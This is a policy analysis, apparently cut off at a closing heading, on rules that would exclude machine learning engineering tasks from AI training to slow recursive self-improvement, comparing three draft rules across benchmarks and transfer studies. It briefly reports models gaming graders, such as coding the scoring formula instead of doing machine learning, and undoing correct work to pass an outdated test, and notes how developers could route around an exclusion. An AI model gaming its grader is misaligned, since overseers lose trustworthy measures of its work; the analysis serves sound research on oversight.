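# Excluding machine learning tasks from AI training: weighing a rule that is too broad against one that is too narrow

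## What a training-task exclusion is and the two ways it can miss

A training-task exclusion is a rule that keeps a defined class of tasks out of an AI model's training. One proposed version covers machine learning engineering, which means building, training, tuning and testing machine learning models and writing the code to do so. AI companies can make a model better at this work by having it practise, and a model that becomes good at it can help build more capable successors. The exclusion would remove that practice. The line is hard to draw because machine learning engineering overlaps with data science, scientific computing and ordinary programming. A rule that is too broad gives up abilities that have little to do with AI research, while one that is too narrow may barely limit the model's ability to do that research.

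### How practice tasks train a model

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times in an environment, which the developer sets up with a starting state, some tools and an automatic grader. The grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call a task agentic when the model carries it out over many steps with tools such as a command line. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* gives as examples a code repository with bugs to fix until the tests pass, a copy of Airbnb to search for the cheapest listings, and a copy of Excel for building pivot tables.

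An environment for machine learning engineering has the same parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. One contest asks for a program that sorts leaves by species. The model receives the data files and a description of the problem, then writes a plan and a program. The environment runs the program on an isolated machine, where it trains a small classifier and predicts the species of a set of test leaves. The grader compares these predictions with the correct species, which the model never sees.

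The score becomes the reward. An attempt that fails outright gets −10. A program that crashes partway earns back 0.1 for each milestone it passed, such as loading the data or building the classifier, so an almost-working program ranks slightly above a hopeless one. A program that produces a valid set of guesses gets its actual contest score, with the sign flipped where a lower score is better. The training program then changes the weights in the direction

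∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

Here, s is the task as the model sees it, a is the program it wrote, and π(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes that program. A(s, a) is how much better the program scored than the model's average attempt. Training makes a program more probable if it beats that average and less probable if it falls short. Yang and colleagues repeated this in batches of 128 attempts until the rewards stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight graphics processors.

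The gains were large. On the leaf contest, where lower is better, the small open model scored 0.884 with prompting alone and 0.124 after training, taking the best of 128 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model of the time, scored 0.436 with prompting alone. Over twelve contests, the trained small model beat the prompted large one by 22% on average. Yang and colleagues had picked contests in which the small model could already produce some valid answer, since RL has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. They also trained the model separately for each contest, mostly on programs written in one go, so their results show the effect of direct practice but not how far the skill spreads to other tasks.

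What a model learns from an environment depends on what the grader rewards, which can differ from what the task's title suggests. In a contest to find the words that carry a tweet's sentiment, an early version of the training led the model to code the scoring formula directly and search the test text for the best-fitting phrase, without doing any machine learning. In another contest, the model settled on a crude method that ran in under a second, because faster programs produce more scored attempts. If two programs are equally probable and one runs a hundred times faster, it returns a hundred times as many attempts in the same period and dominates the updates. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each update by the program's running time.

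An exclusion rule that covered the leaf contest would stop the developer from running this loop on it. The rule would not remove the textbooks, papers and code about machine learning used earlier in training, or any environment outside the excluded class. The developer could still use the contest as a test, as long as it didn't use the scores to update the model's weights. The rule would also need to cover supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Developers reuse successful attempts as these examples, so a rule that mentioned only RL would let the same tasks back in.

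### Why anyone would leave these tasks out

The worry is about a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that if a model takes over part of AI research, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of it, and the one after that arrives sooner still. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, describe two ways the loop could do harm. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to each new capability, including any that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research and development (R&D) the most worrying capability, because very fast progress would turn systems that are easy to control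 into systems that may not be. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 20 of 25 AI experts rated the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk.

AI systems already do a good deal of this work. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed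 system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to their *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether progress as a whole has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It put the company's recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, in findings quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But IFP, a US think tank, points to independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

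Part of the gap comes from which models each side counts. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with an otherwise steady pace. METR's figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's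 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI's numbers suggest a milder acceleration. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own version has risen by 14 a year since late 2024, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

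Even a doubling of speed would be far from a runaway loop. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, calculates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though it concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Some experts at the workshop expected rapid progress towards high automation, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works. Anyone who writes an exclusion rule now must therefore do so while nobody can say with confidence how large the danger is.

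### Training exclusion, use restriction and capability ban

A training-task exclusion keeps certain tasks out of a model's training. A use restriction leaves the model able to do the work, but the developer blocks customers who ask for it. Blocking customers does little about AI research inside the companies, because each developer would decide whether the block applied to its own staff. Toner and colleagues report that staff often use new models for research before the public gets them.

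A capability ban applies to what a trained system can do, however it gained the ability. Forethought sketches a ban that would make it illegal, above a set amount of computing power, to train a system that meaningfully improves the automation of AI R&D. This follows the danger more closely than any list of tasks can, but somebody has to measure the ability and decide how much is too much. A commenter on the piece raises this problem, asking what a bright line would look like. Forethought argues that the law already punishes financial fraud without listing every form it takes, and that so few companies can afford training runs of that size that inspectors could watch them closely.

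An inspector can check compliance with an exclusion before training starts by comparing the list of training environments with the rule. But a developer can comply fully and still produce a model that is good at AI research, if other training supplied the skill.

For machine learning engineering, the exclusion remains a proposal. As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have announced that it keeps such tasks out of training, and no law in force appears to require it. A company could be doing so quietly, since developers do not generally publish lists of their training environments. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests it does not plan to exclude these tasks. The idea is not prominent among policy specialists either. IFP makes 23 recommendations on automated AI R&D, from transparency laws to chip controls, and none would remove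 tasks from training.

### Why any such rule will misfire

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of why rules fit their purposes imperfectly. In his example, a restaurant owner bans dogs after one runs about and bothers the diners. The purpose is to spare customers a nuisance, but the rule is a generalisation that covers only dogs, because dogs as a class are likely enough to be one. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as a guide dog that would have slept under the table. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover, such as a customer who shouts into a phone all evening.

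The owner could avoid both by judging each visitor on the merits, but then the sign would be pointless. For Schauer, a rule is a rule only if people follow it even when it serves its purpose badly. In return, they get predictability and don't have to argue about the purpose in every case. That trade matters for AI training because there are so many tasks to review. Toner and colleagues report that one employee of a leading AI company told the workshop he was using AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments. Nobody is likely to weigh each of those against the aim of limiting AI research ability, so a workable rule has to rely on features a reviewer can see quickly, such as whether the task involves training a model.

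Suppose the rule says exactly that. One of the contests that Yang and colleagues used is about predicting the properties of materials that conduct electricity and let light through. Practice on it cut the small model's error from 0.178 to 0.059. The rule would forbid that practice, although materials scientists have the most to gain from it. This case is similar to the guide dog's, except that some of the skill in tuning a small predictor may carry over to AI research. The rule's purpose therefore gives a weak reason to cover the task, whereas the purpose of the restaurant's rule gave no reason to cover the guide dog.

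Suppose a training environment requires the model to make a numerical library run faster without breaking its tests. The task doesn't involve training a model, so the rule allows it. But Toner and colleagues list finding bugs and gaining efficiency among the things research engineers at AI companies do, and faster numerical code lets a developer run more experiments on the same hardware. A developer could fill a training run with such tasks without breaking the rule.

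A rule that is too broad loses benefits that people can name in advance and that are spread over many users, such as better predictions for a chemist or a hospital statistician. A rule that is too narrow may defeat its own purpose, because a model that learns AI research from the remaining tasks will still speed up the development of its successors, and the developer will have given up the excluded tasks for nothing. This risk does not by itself show that the rule should be broad, since the loss from breadth is close to certain and recurs with every new model, while the loss from narrowness depends on transfer (the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another) and on whether the feedback loop is closer to METR's estimate or to Naam's.

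## Three candidate rules and the tasks each removes

A rule's wording determines how much it gives up and how much it lets through. The three drafts below cover a range of wordings and apply to any training that changes a model's weights, but not to testing. "Agent" means the AI model doing the task, not any model it builds.

- Narrow rule: do not train an agent on a task whose deliverable is a better general-purpose language model, of any size, or a better way to train one.
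- Middle rule: do not train an agent on a task in which it trains, tunes or evaluates a neural network, or speeds up code that does.
- Broad rule: do not train an agent on a task in which it fits any model to data, or uses machine learning libraries, accelerators (chips such as GPUs, which do many calculations at once) or training-cluster software.

The middle rule forbids every task the narrow rule does, and the broad rule forbids every task the middle rule does.

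The narrow rule relies on a task's purpose, the middle rule on the agent's activity, and the broad rule mostly on the agent's tools. Applying them requires a few definitions. The deliverable is whatever the grader scores. A general-purpose language model is one meant to handle text on any subject, so a model of protein sequences does not count. A whole training program counts as a way to train a language model, but a part that other programs could also use, such as the code that loads data, does not. Evaluating a network means running it to measure its performance.

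### Thirteen tasks under the three rules

The table applies the rules to thirteen example tasks. The last column is a rough judgement of how closely each task resembles research that makes AI models more capable. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and a data loader reads data from storage and passes it to the training program. An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to find out what information the model represents.

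| Task | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Resemblance to AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the time needed to pretrain a small language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Devise a post-training recipe that makes a language model follow instructions better | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Write a faster GPU kernel for a neural-network layer | No | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Speed up the data loader that feeds a training run | No | Yes | Yes | Close |
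| Choose the next experiment from a folder of training results | No | No | No | Close |
| Train an interpretability probe on a language model | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Fix a bug in a machine learning library | No | No | Yes | Partial |
| Fix a bug in a distributed file system used on training clusters | No | No | Yes | Partial |
| Train a neural network to forecast hurricanes | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
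| Train a neural network to predict protein structures | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Predict taxi fares from a table of past trips (a Kaggle contest) | No | Only if the agent uses a neural network | Yes | Slight |
| Solve differential equations on a GPU | No | No | Yes | Slight |
| Fit a regression to clinical-trial results | No | No | Yes | Slight |

The narrow rule covers only two of the five tasks that closely resemble AI research. It permits the kernel and data loader tasks because each involves only a component, although a developer who wants faster training needs both. The rule can also cover too much. A recipe that makes a chatbot more honest counts as a better way to train a general-purpose language model, so the rule would stop agents from practising some safety research.

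The middle rule also removes the kernel and the data loader, but it takes in the hurricane and protein networks too, whose main users are outside AI research. The probe is harder to judge because researchers use probes to check models for safety, but understanding a model can also help them improve it. The rule permits both bug fixes, even though AI researchers depend on the software. The word "evaluates" also covers more than a drafter might intend. An agent testing a customer-service chatbot's answers is evaluating a neural network, though most people would call the work ordinary software testing.

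The broad rule removes almost every task, including the clinical-trial regression, which a statistician could run on a laptop. It removes the equation solver only because the solver runs on a GPU. A version for ordinary processors would be allowed even if the mathematics were identical.

None of the rules covers choosing the next experiment, a task in which the agent reads results and writes a recommendation without training anything or using a machine learning library. A drafter could cover this task only by adding a clause about subject matter, such as "any task about how to improve AI models", and reviewers would then have to decide which tasks fit that description.

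### The rules applied to real task sets

Published benchmarks show how the rules would work on tasks that other people wrote. METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering, so a rule aimed at AI research should cover all seven of its environments. In five of them the agent works on a language model or its training:

- shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing what it does
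- repair a model whose embeddings, the numbers that stand for words, are scrambled
- turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a useful chatbot
- build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation
- predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments

The narrow rule covers these five. In the sixth environment the agent writes a fast GPU kernel that computes running totals, and in the seventh it writes prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust. The middle rule covers the Rust environment, because the agent has to measure GPT-3.5's answers, but not the kernel, because running totals are not specific to neural networks. Only the broad rule covers all seven. The middle rule would also have covered the kernel if METR had picked a calculation from inside a neural network.

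*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct target, because it packages 13 AI research tasks so that developers can train agents on them with RL. Many of the tasks involve training networks for images or language. Others call for an algorithm, such as code that plays a strategy in a game-theory problem, or a method for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. These tasks need only an ordinary processor, with no data or machine learning library, so even the broad rule would permit them. Permitting them probably does little harm, since game strategies have little to do with building language models.

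MLE-bench is the largest collection of machine learning contests among these sets. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle contests, dropped those run by the community, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each one, and a contest qualified only if winning a medal took skills relevant to modern machine learning. Chan and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the contests in under two hours, excluding model training time, while 15 would take more than ten hours.

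Most of the contests are on subjects far from AI research. At least a dozen use medical images or recordings, including scans for breast cancer and neck fractures. In others, the agent identifies whales, predicts volcanic eruptions or detects ink in ancient scrolls. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent can't write predictions from its own knowledge and has to build a separate model, so the broad rule covers all 75 contests. The middle rule covers most of them, because neural networks are the standard method for images, sound and text.

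The narrow rule excludes few contests, if any. In one contest, the agent builds a predictor of which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. AI companies use such predictors to supply rewards in post-training, but the rule permits the contest because the agent delivers a predictor and not a language model.

This result is awkward for the narrow rule, because Chan and colleagues built the benchmark partly to track the risk that automated engineers will speed up AI research. They concede that the contests cover only part of that work. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success, whereas AI researchers often have to work out the data and the measure for themselves. But the contests still exercise several core skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. Only experiments can show how far practice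 on medical scans would carry over to language models.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out from a command line, mixes AI work with many other kinds. The first release of version 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, which *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) lists as software, science, machine learning, operations, security, hardware and media. According to Terminal-Bench, agents hand in files such as trained model weights and GPU code, but also music scores and engineering drawings. The task names in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) suggest that around a dozen tasks concern AI models or the systems that train and run them. One is called "jax-speedrun-gpu", after a machine learning library, and another is called "pretrain-shard-corruption", which is presumably about damaged training data files.

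Two more names refer to vLLM and SGLang, programs that run finished language models for users. The middle rule would permit tasks that speed up these programs, since serving a model is not training, tuning or evaluating it. But faster serving software also shortens RL training, which requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts. Mehta and colleagues used SGLang to generate these attempts when they trained a coding agent. Adding "runs" to the activities in the middle rule would exclude such tasks, but the rule would then cover any application that contains a neural network, from translation software to photo search.

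Task labels from an older version of the benchmark give a rough idea of how many more tasks a broader rule would remove. Of the 89 tasks in version 2, four are labeled "model training", eight "data science" and eight "scientific computing", according to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*. A rule covering only model training would remove four tasks, while one covering all three labels could remove 20, more than a fifth of the set. The broader rule's total could be lower, because some scientific computing needs neither fitted models nor accelerators, or higher, because some of the 26 software engineering tasks may use machine learning libraries.

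### The work inside AI research

Benchmarks contain only tasks that their makers could package and grade. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead starts from the work of frontier AI companies, which it divides into more than sixty tasks based on published research and brainstorming. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found O\*NET itself too coarse for this purpose because, for example, its first task for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

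Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI splits "run" into three parts. The first is monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing problems as they appear. The middle rule covers this if the agent restarts or adjusts the training, but perhaps not if it only reads the charts and raises an alarm. The second part is keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and the third is keeping the service that runs finished models fast and stable. Only the broad rule covers these two, and cloud companies that do no AI research need much the same skills.

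The three rules mostly do not cover the "decide" and "communicate" categories. Epoch AI gives judging whether to scale up a post-training recipe as an example of research taste. An agent could practise this by reading past results and making a recommendation, as in the table's task of choosing the next experiment. The gap may matter little at present, because good judgement is hard to grade automatically. But a company with years of experiment records could hide the outcomes, have the agent predict them, and reward accurate predictions. No rule based on activities or tools would exclude that environment, even though it trains one of the most valuable skills in AI research.

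Epoch AI decided against sorting its list by stage of model development, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear in several stages. A rule that excluded work on pretraining but allowed work on post-training would have the same problem, since an agent could practise much of the same coding through the permitted tasks. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways unlike today's human research. If they do, a rule based on the current list would miss the work that mattered.

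### What an auditor can see

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar difficulty in counting AI jobs. It separates the question of which roles should count from the question of which signals, such as job titles or required skills, will identify them. An auditor of training tasks also has to rely on signals, and the three rules differ in how good those signals are.

Tools are the easiest to check, because an environment normally comes with a list of installed software and a hardware request that a program can search in seconds. Terminal-Bench 3.0 already has a published subset of tasks that need no GPU, according to Shaw. But the presence of a tool doesn't show that the agent needs it. In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues gave agents the same machine for every contest, with one GPU and a standard set of software packages, so a search for GPUs would flag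 the contest with a table of taxi fares as well as the one with brain scans.

The absence of a tool is no more reliable. Chan and colleagues also ran the contests without a GPU, using GPT-4o and a program that repeatedly prompted it to improve its entry. The agent won medals in 9.1% of contests without a GPU and 8.7% with one, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer could therefore remove the GPUs from environments like these and keep much of the machine learning practice, so the clause on accelerators does little unless the rule also covers libraries and model fitting.

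Activity is harder to observe because the task description often leaves the method open. An agent asked to predict taxi fares may train a neural network or use decision trees, which work well on tables of data. An agent may also do neither. The list of known faults in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code includes a contest about requests for free pizza in which one data field gives away the answer, so an agent can score perfectly without learning any pattern. An auditor has to look at the agent's attempts to know what it did.

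The number of attempts makes this laborious. Mehta and colleagues trained on only 1,700 tasks, but each of their 108 rounds produced 128 attempts, or about 13,800 in all. An auditor would need software to read that many logs, and such software makes mistakes. When Chan and colleagues had a small language model check medal-winning entries for rule-breaking, it flagged 14.1% of those by OpenAI's o1-preview as predictions written by hand. Human reviewers found that all of these flags were false. It would take less work to run each environment a few times before training and classify it by what the agent does, though the agent may change its method during training.

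Under the narrow rule, the grader is the best evidence of a task's purpose. If it scores a language model's error on unseen text, or the time a training program takes to reach a given error, a reader can tell from a few lines of code what the task is meant to produce. File types help less, since the weights of a hurricane network and a chatbot can be stored in the same format. The grader also can't show why a developer wants an agent to write faster kernels or data loaders. The narrow rule permits all such components, so an auditor doesn't need to know the reason. That makes the rule easier to audit, but it also means the rule doesn't exclude much of the engineering that AI research depends on.

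## How much AI research ability a narrow rule leaves

The narrow rule removes practice at improving general-purpose language models and allows almost everything else. How far it limits AI research ability depends on how much of that ability a model can pick up from the remaining tasks. A convenient measure is residual ability, the share of the gain from training that survives the exclusion:

residual ability = (score without the excluded tasks − starting score) / (score with all tasks − starting score)

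Residual ability is the share of full training's gain on a test of AI research that a model still makes under the rule. If full training raises a model's score from 20 to 60, and training under the rule raises it from 20 to 50, residual ability is 30/40, or 75%. Measuring this requires an ablation, in which researchers compare two models trained identically except that one skips the excluded tasks. Nobody appears to have published such an ablation for machine learning engineering, so any estimate has to rely on experiments that measured related effects, mostly those of direct practice or transfer.

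### What direct practice adds

Direct practice on machine learning contests produces large but uneven gains. Yang and colleagues used RL to train a small model on 12 contests and tested it on the same ones. It beat the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall but did worse on three of the contests. In one of those three, which involved matching phrases from patents, it scored 0.527 against the larger model's 0.805.

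In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a model on machine learning contests it had not practised. They started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that could already write code and use tools. The model first imitated examples of general coding and tool use, then examples of machine learning contests and scientific tasks, and finally learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. One attempt can last for hours and include many experiments, so the training program gave a reward each time an experiment returned a result and applied it to all the decisions since the previous result. A mistake that caused an error earned −1, a valid entry below medal standard −0.4, a bronze or silver medal 1 and a gold medal 2. Later entries gained or lost 0.2 depending on whether they beat the one before.

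The trained model won medals in 72.7% of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite, a subset of MLE-bench, up from 37.9% before training. With tools supplied by Claude Code instead, the rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%, so the gain did not depend on one set of tools. After training, the fairly small model matched the much larger Kimi K3 and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.3%. Its scores also rose on other work, including designing algorithms and improving the code that surrounds an AI agent. The rise from 37.9% to 72.7% reflects all three training stages, so some of it may come from the general coding examples.

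The narrow rule would allow nearly all of this practice, and a developer would not run short of such tasks. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes RL on the 134 machine learning contests left after removing 68 that overlap with MLE-bench. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses artificial tasks instead of real contests.

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) automatically produced whole research tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics, such as multiplayer games and spotting anomalies in tables. For each topic, the system looked for a real dataset, and GPT-5 wrote a simple starting program and a grader. The system then tried the task and repaired or rewrote the code if something broke. This produced 555 working environments. Cai and colleagues collected GPT-5's attempts at them and kept about 17,000 of the better ones for smaller models to imitate.

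On MLGym, the combined score rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On a second set of research tasks, MLAgentBench, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across three evaluation runs. The main results don't compare these models with ones that imitated the same amount of ordinary coding, and some of the improvement seems to come from better general working habits. Before training, the models mostly failed by repeating the same useless edit until they ran out of turns. After training, they mostly escaped these loops and most often failed by submitting work in the wrong format.

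Cai and colleagues tested their trained agents on AutoResearch, in which an agent receives the training script of a small language model and looks for settings that reduce the model's error on unseen text. The narrow rule excludes this kind of task from training. The trained agents did 5% better than the baselines, and their first proposals were already good, even though their training topics ranged far beyond language models. The narrow rule would probably have removed some of the 555 training tasks, and nobody has measured how much those tasks contributed to the result.

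### Transfer from coding and office work

A stricter rule would also remove the contests and the synthetic research tasks, leaving a model to learn from ordinary software work. Mehta and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such work teaches. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 asked for a specific change to an existing code repository and 700 asked the model to produce something from a command line. The reward was the fraction of hidden tests passed, but even an attempt that passed every test earned nothing if it broke something that used to work. After one pass through the tasks, they compared the original and trained models on six benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks.

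| Benchmark | What it asks for | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix issues in code repositories | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Add new features to repositories | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
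| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder, longer command-line tasks | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems over several hours | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Every score went up, but the samples are small and Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. The largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is also the least certain, because it amounts to four more tasks out of 20. Pooling the results gives a more informative estimate, an average gain of 7.0 points with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This estimate leaves out Terminal-Bench 3 because version 4 repeats most of it.

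Mehta and colleagues then read pairs of attempts at the same task to see what had changed. The original model usually had enough knowledge but stopped too early. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. Another task was to write a solver for a two-dimensional equation without reference answers. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check, which exposed a fault. None of the training tasks involved solvers of this kind.

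Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge of any field. They looked mainly at tasks that only the trained model had solved, so their account explains its successes better than its many remaining failures.

The same habits are useful in AI research. Someone testing a new training method has to check that the comparison is fair and that no test data has leaked into the training set, and a model that looks for independent evidence should be better at this. But the experiment does not show how far this benefit extends to AI research. Mehta and colleagues give no separate results for the machine learning tasks in these benchmarks. The numbers would be tiny anyway, since the trained model solved only eight tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 and five in SWE-Marathon across all subjects. They also do not say whether any of their own 700 command-line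 tasks involved machine learning, so we do not know what the model would have learned without such tasks.

In a companion study, Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. The tasks covered 27 categories of work and included no coding, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This 5.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 4.7 points that the coding tasks later added to Kimi K2.7 Code's score on the same benchmark, though Kimi started at 60% and had less room to improve.

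Surge AI explains the result by a loop that all long tasks share: set a goal, act, look at what happened, and compare it with the goal. In one software task, the original model wrote a parser that kept certain line endings, as instructed. It then found an old test that required the parser to remove them, and undid its correct work to pass the test. The office-trained model correctly treated the test as out of date. Across the benchmark, it also ran tests earlier and more often, and made smaller changes. Surge AI presents its explanation as an interpretation of behaviour and does not claim to know what changed inside the model.

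Surge AI sells training tasks to AI developers, so it benefits if people believe that a small set of its tasks teaches general skills. As safeguards in the coding study, Mehta and colleagues decided in advance which version of the model to test, did not tune the training on any benchmark, and checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark. A replication by a group with no financial interest in the result would still be very useful.

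### Where transfer falls short

Other researchers have found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had practised and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Results varied widely, and one coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions that require specialist knowledge. None improved significantly on the other two areas combined.

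The results by subject are more useful to a rule-maker. Practice in mathematics improved performance in code, and practice in code improved mathematics. Among the 18 existing models, those that had practised only code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. But practice in either did not help with law, medicine or finance. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing scattered and conflicting evidence. Practice on specialist questions did improve mathematics, which fits Surge AI's finding that practice on office work can improve coding.

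Machine learning engineering is largely writing code that either works or fails, so this pattern suggests that permitted coding tasks would help with it. Interpreting ambiguous results is more like the subjects that did not benefit. However, the evidence applies only loosely here, because Hu and colleagues tested small models on short-answer questions and did not test agents.

The method of training also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* examines more than 20 models and reports that most of the models that excelled at mathematics did not improve in other areas. In its controlled experiments, models that learned from their own attempts through RL transferred their skills better than models that imitated answers from elsewhere. Developers who rely on RL may therefore see more transfer than the imitation studies suggest.

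Training an agent on one coding task does not always improve its performance on a closely related one. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained only to fix reported bugs. Training on one collection of bug-fixing examples cut the agent's success rate at writing software tests from 9.0% to 2.8%, and training on another cut it to 4.4%, but training on a third raised it to 10.6%. The first two collections came from about ten repositories each and the third from 128, so the variety of repositories may explain the difference. In a separate comparison, an agent learned more from 500 examples drawn from 500 repositories than from 500 examples drawn from seven.

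Xie and colleagues also designed training tasks that would transfer. The agent finds a function from a description, marks the code that a bug report refers to, traces which functions another function calls, or rewrites a function that the researchers have deleted, but it never repairs a bug. After imitating about 4,500 examples, the agent fixed 32.4% of the bugs in a standard benchmark, up from 7.0%. Training on the best of the bug-fixing collections, with about 5,000 examples, brought the same agent to 40.2%. The indirect tasks thus produced a gain of 25.4 points, or 77% of the 33.2 points gained from direct practice.

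Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how much ability a narrow rule leaves. But it concerns bug fixing, and the researchers chose the indirect tasks because they expected them to transfer. A developer's ordinary mix of tasks might transfer less well, although a developer who wanted to get around a rule could also choose tasks for how well they transfer.

Further tests by Xie and colleagues indicate what makes a task transfer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent wrote its plan in a message instead of editing files. Programming puzzles that fit in one file helped little, even inside a dummy repository. The agent learned more from longer attempts than from shorter ones. An environment in which the agent explores a large codebase, makes changes and acts on the results may therefore build research engineering skills even if its subject is unrelated to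 AI.

### Choosing experiments

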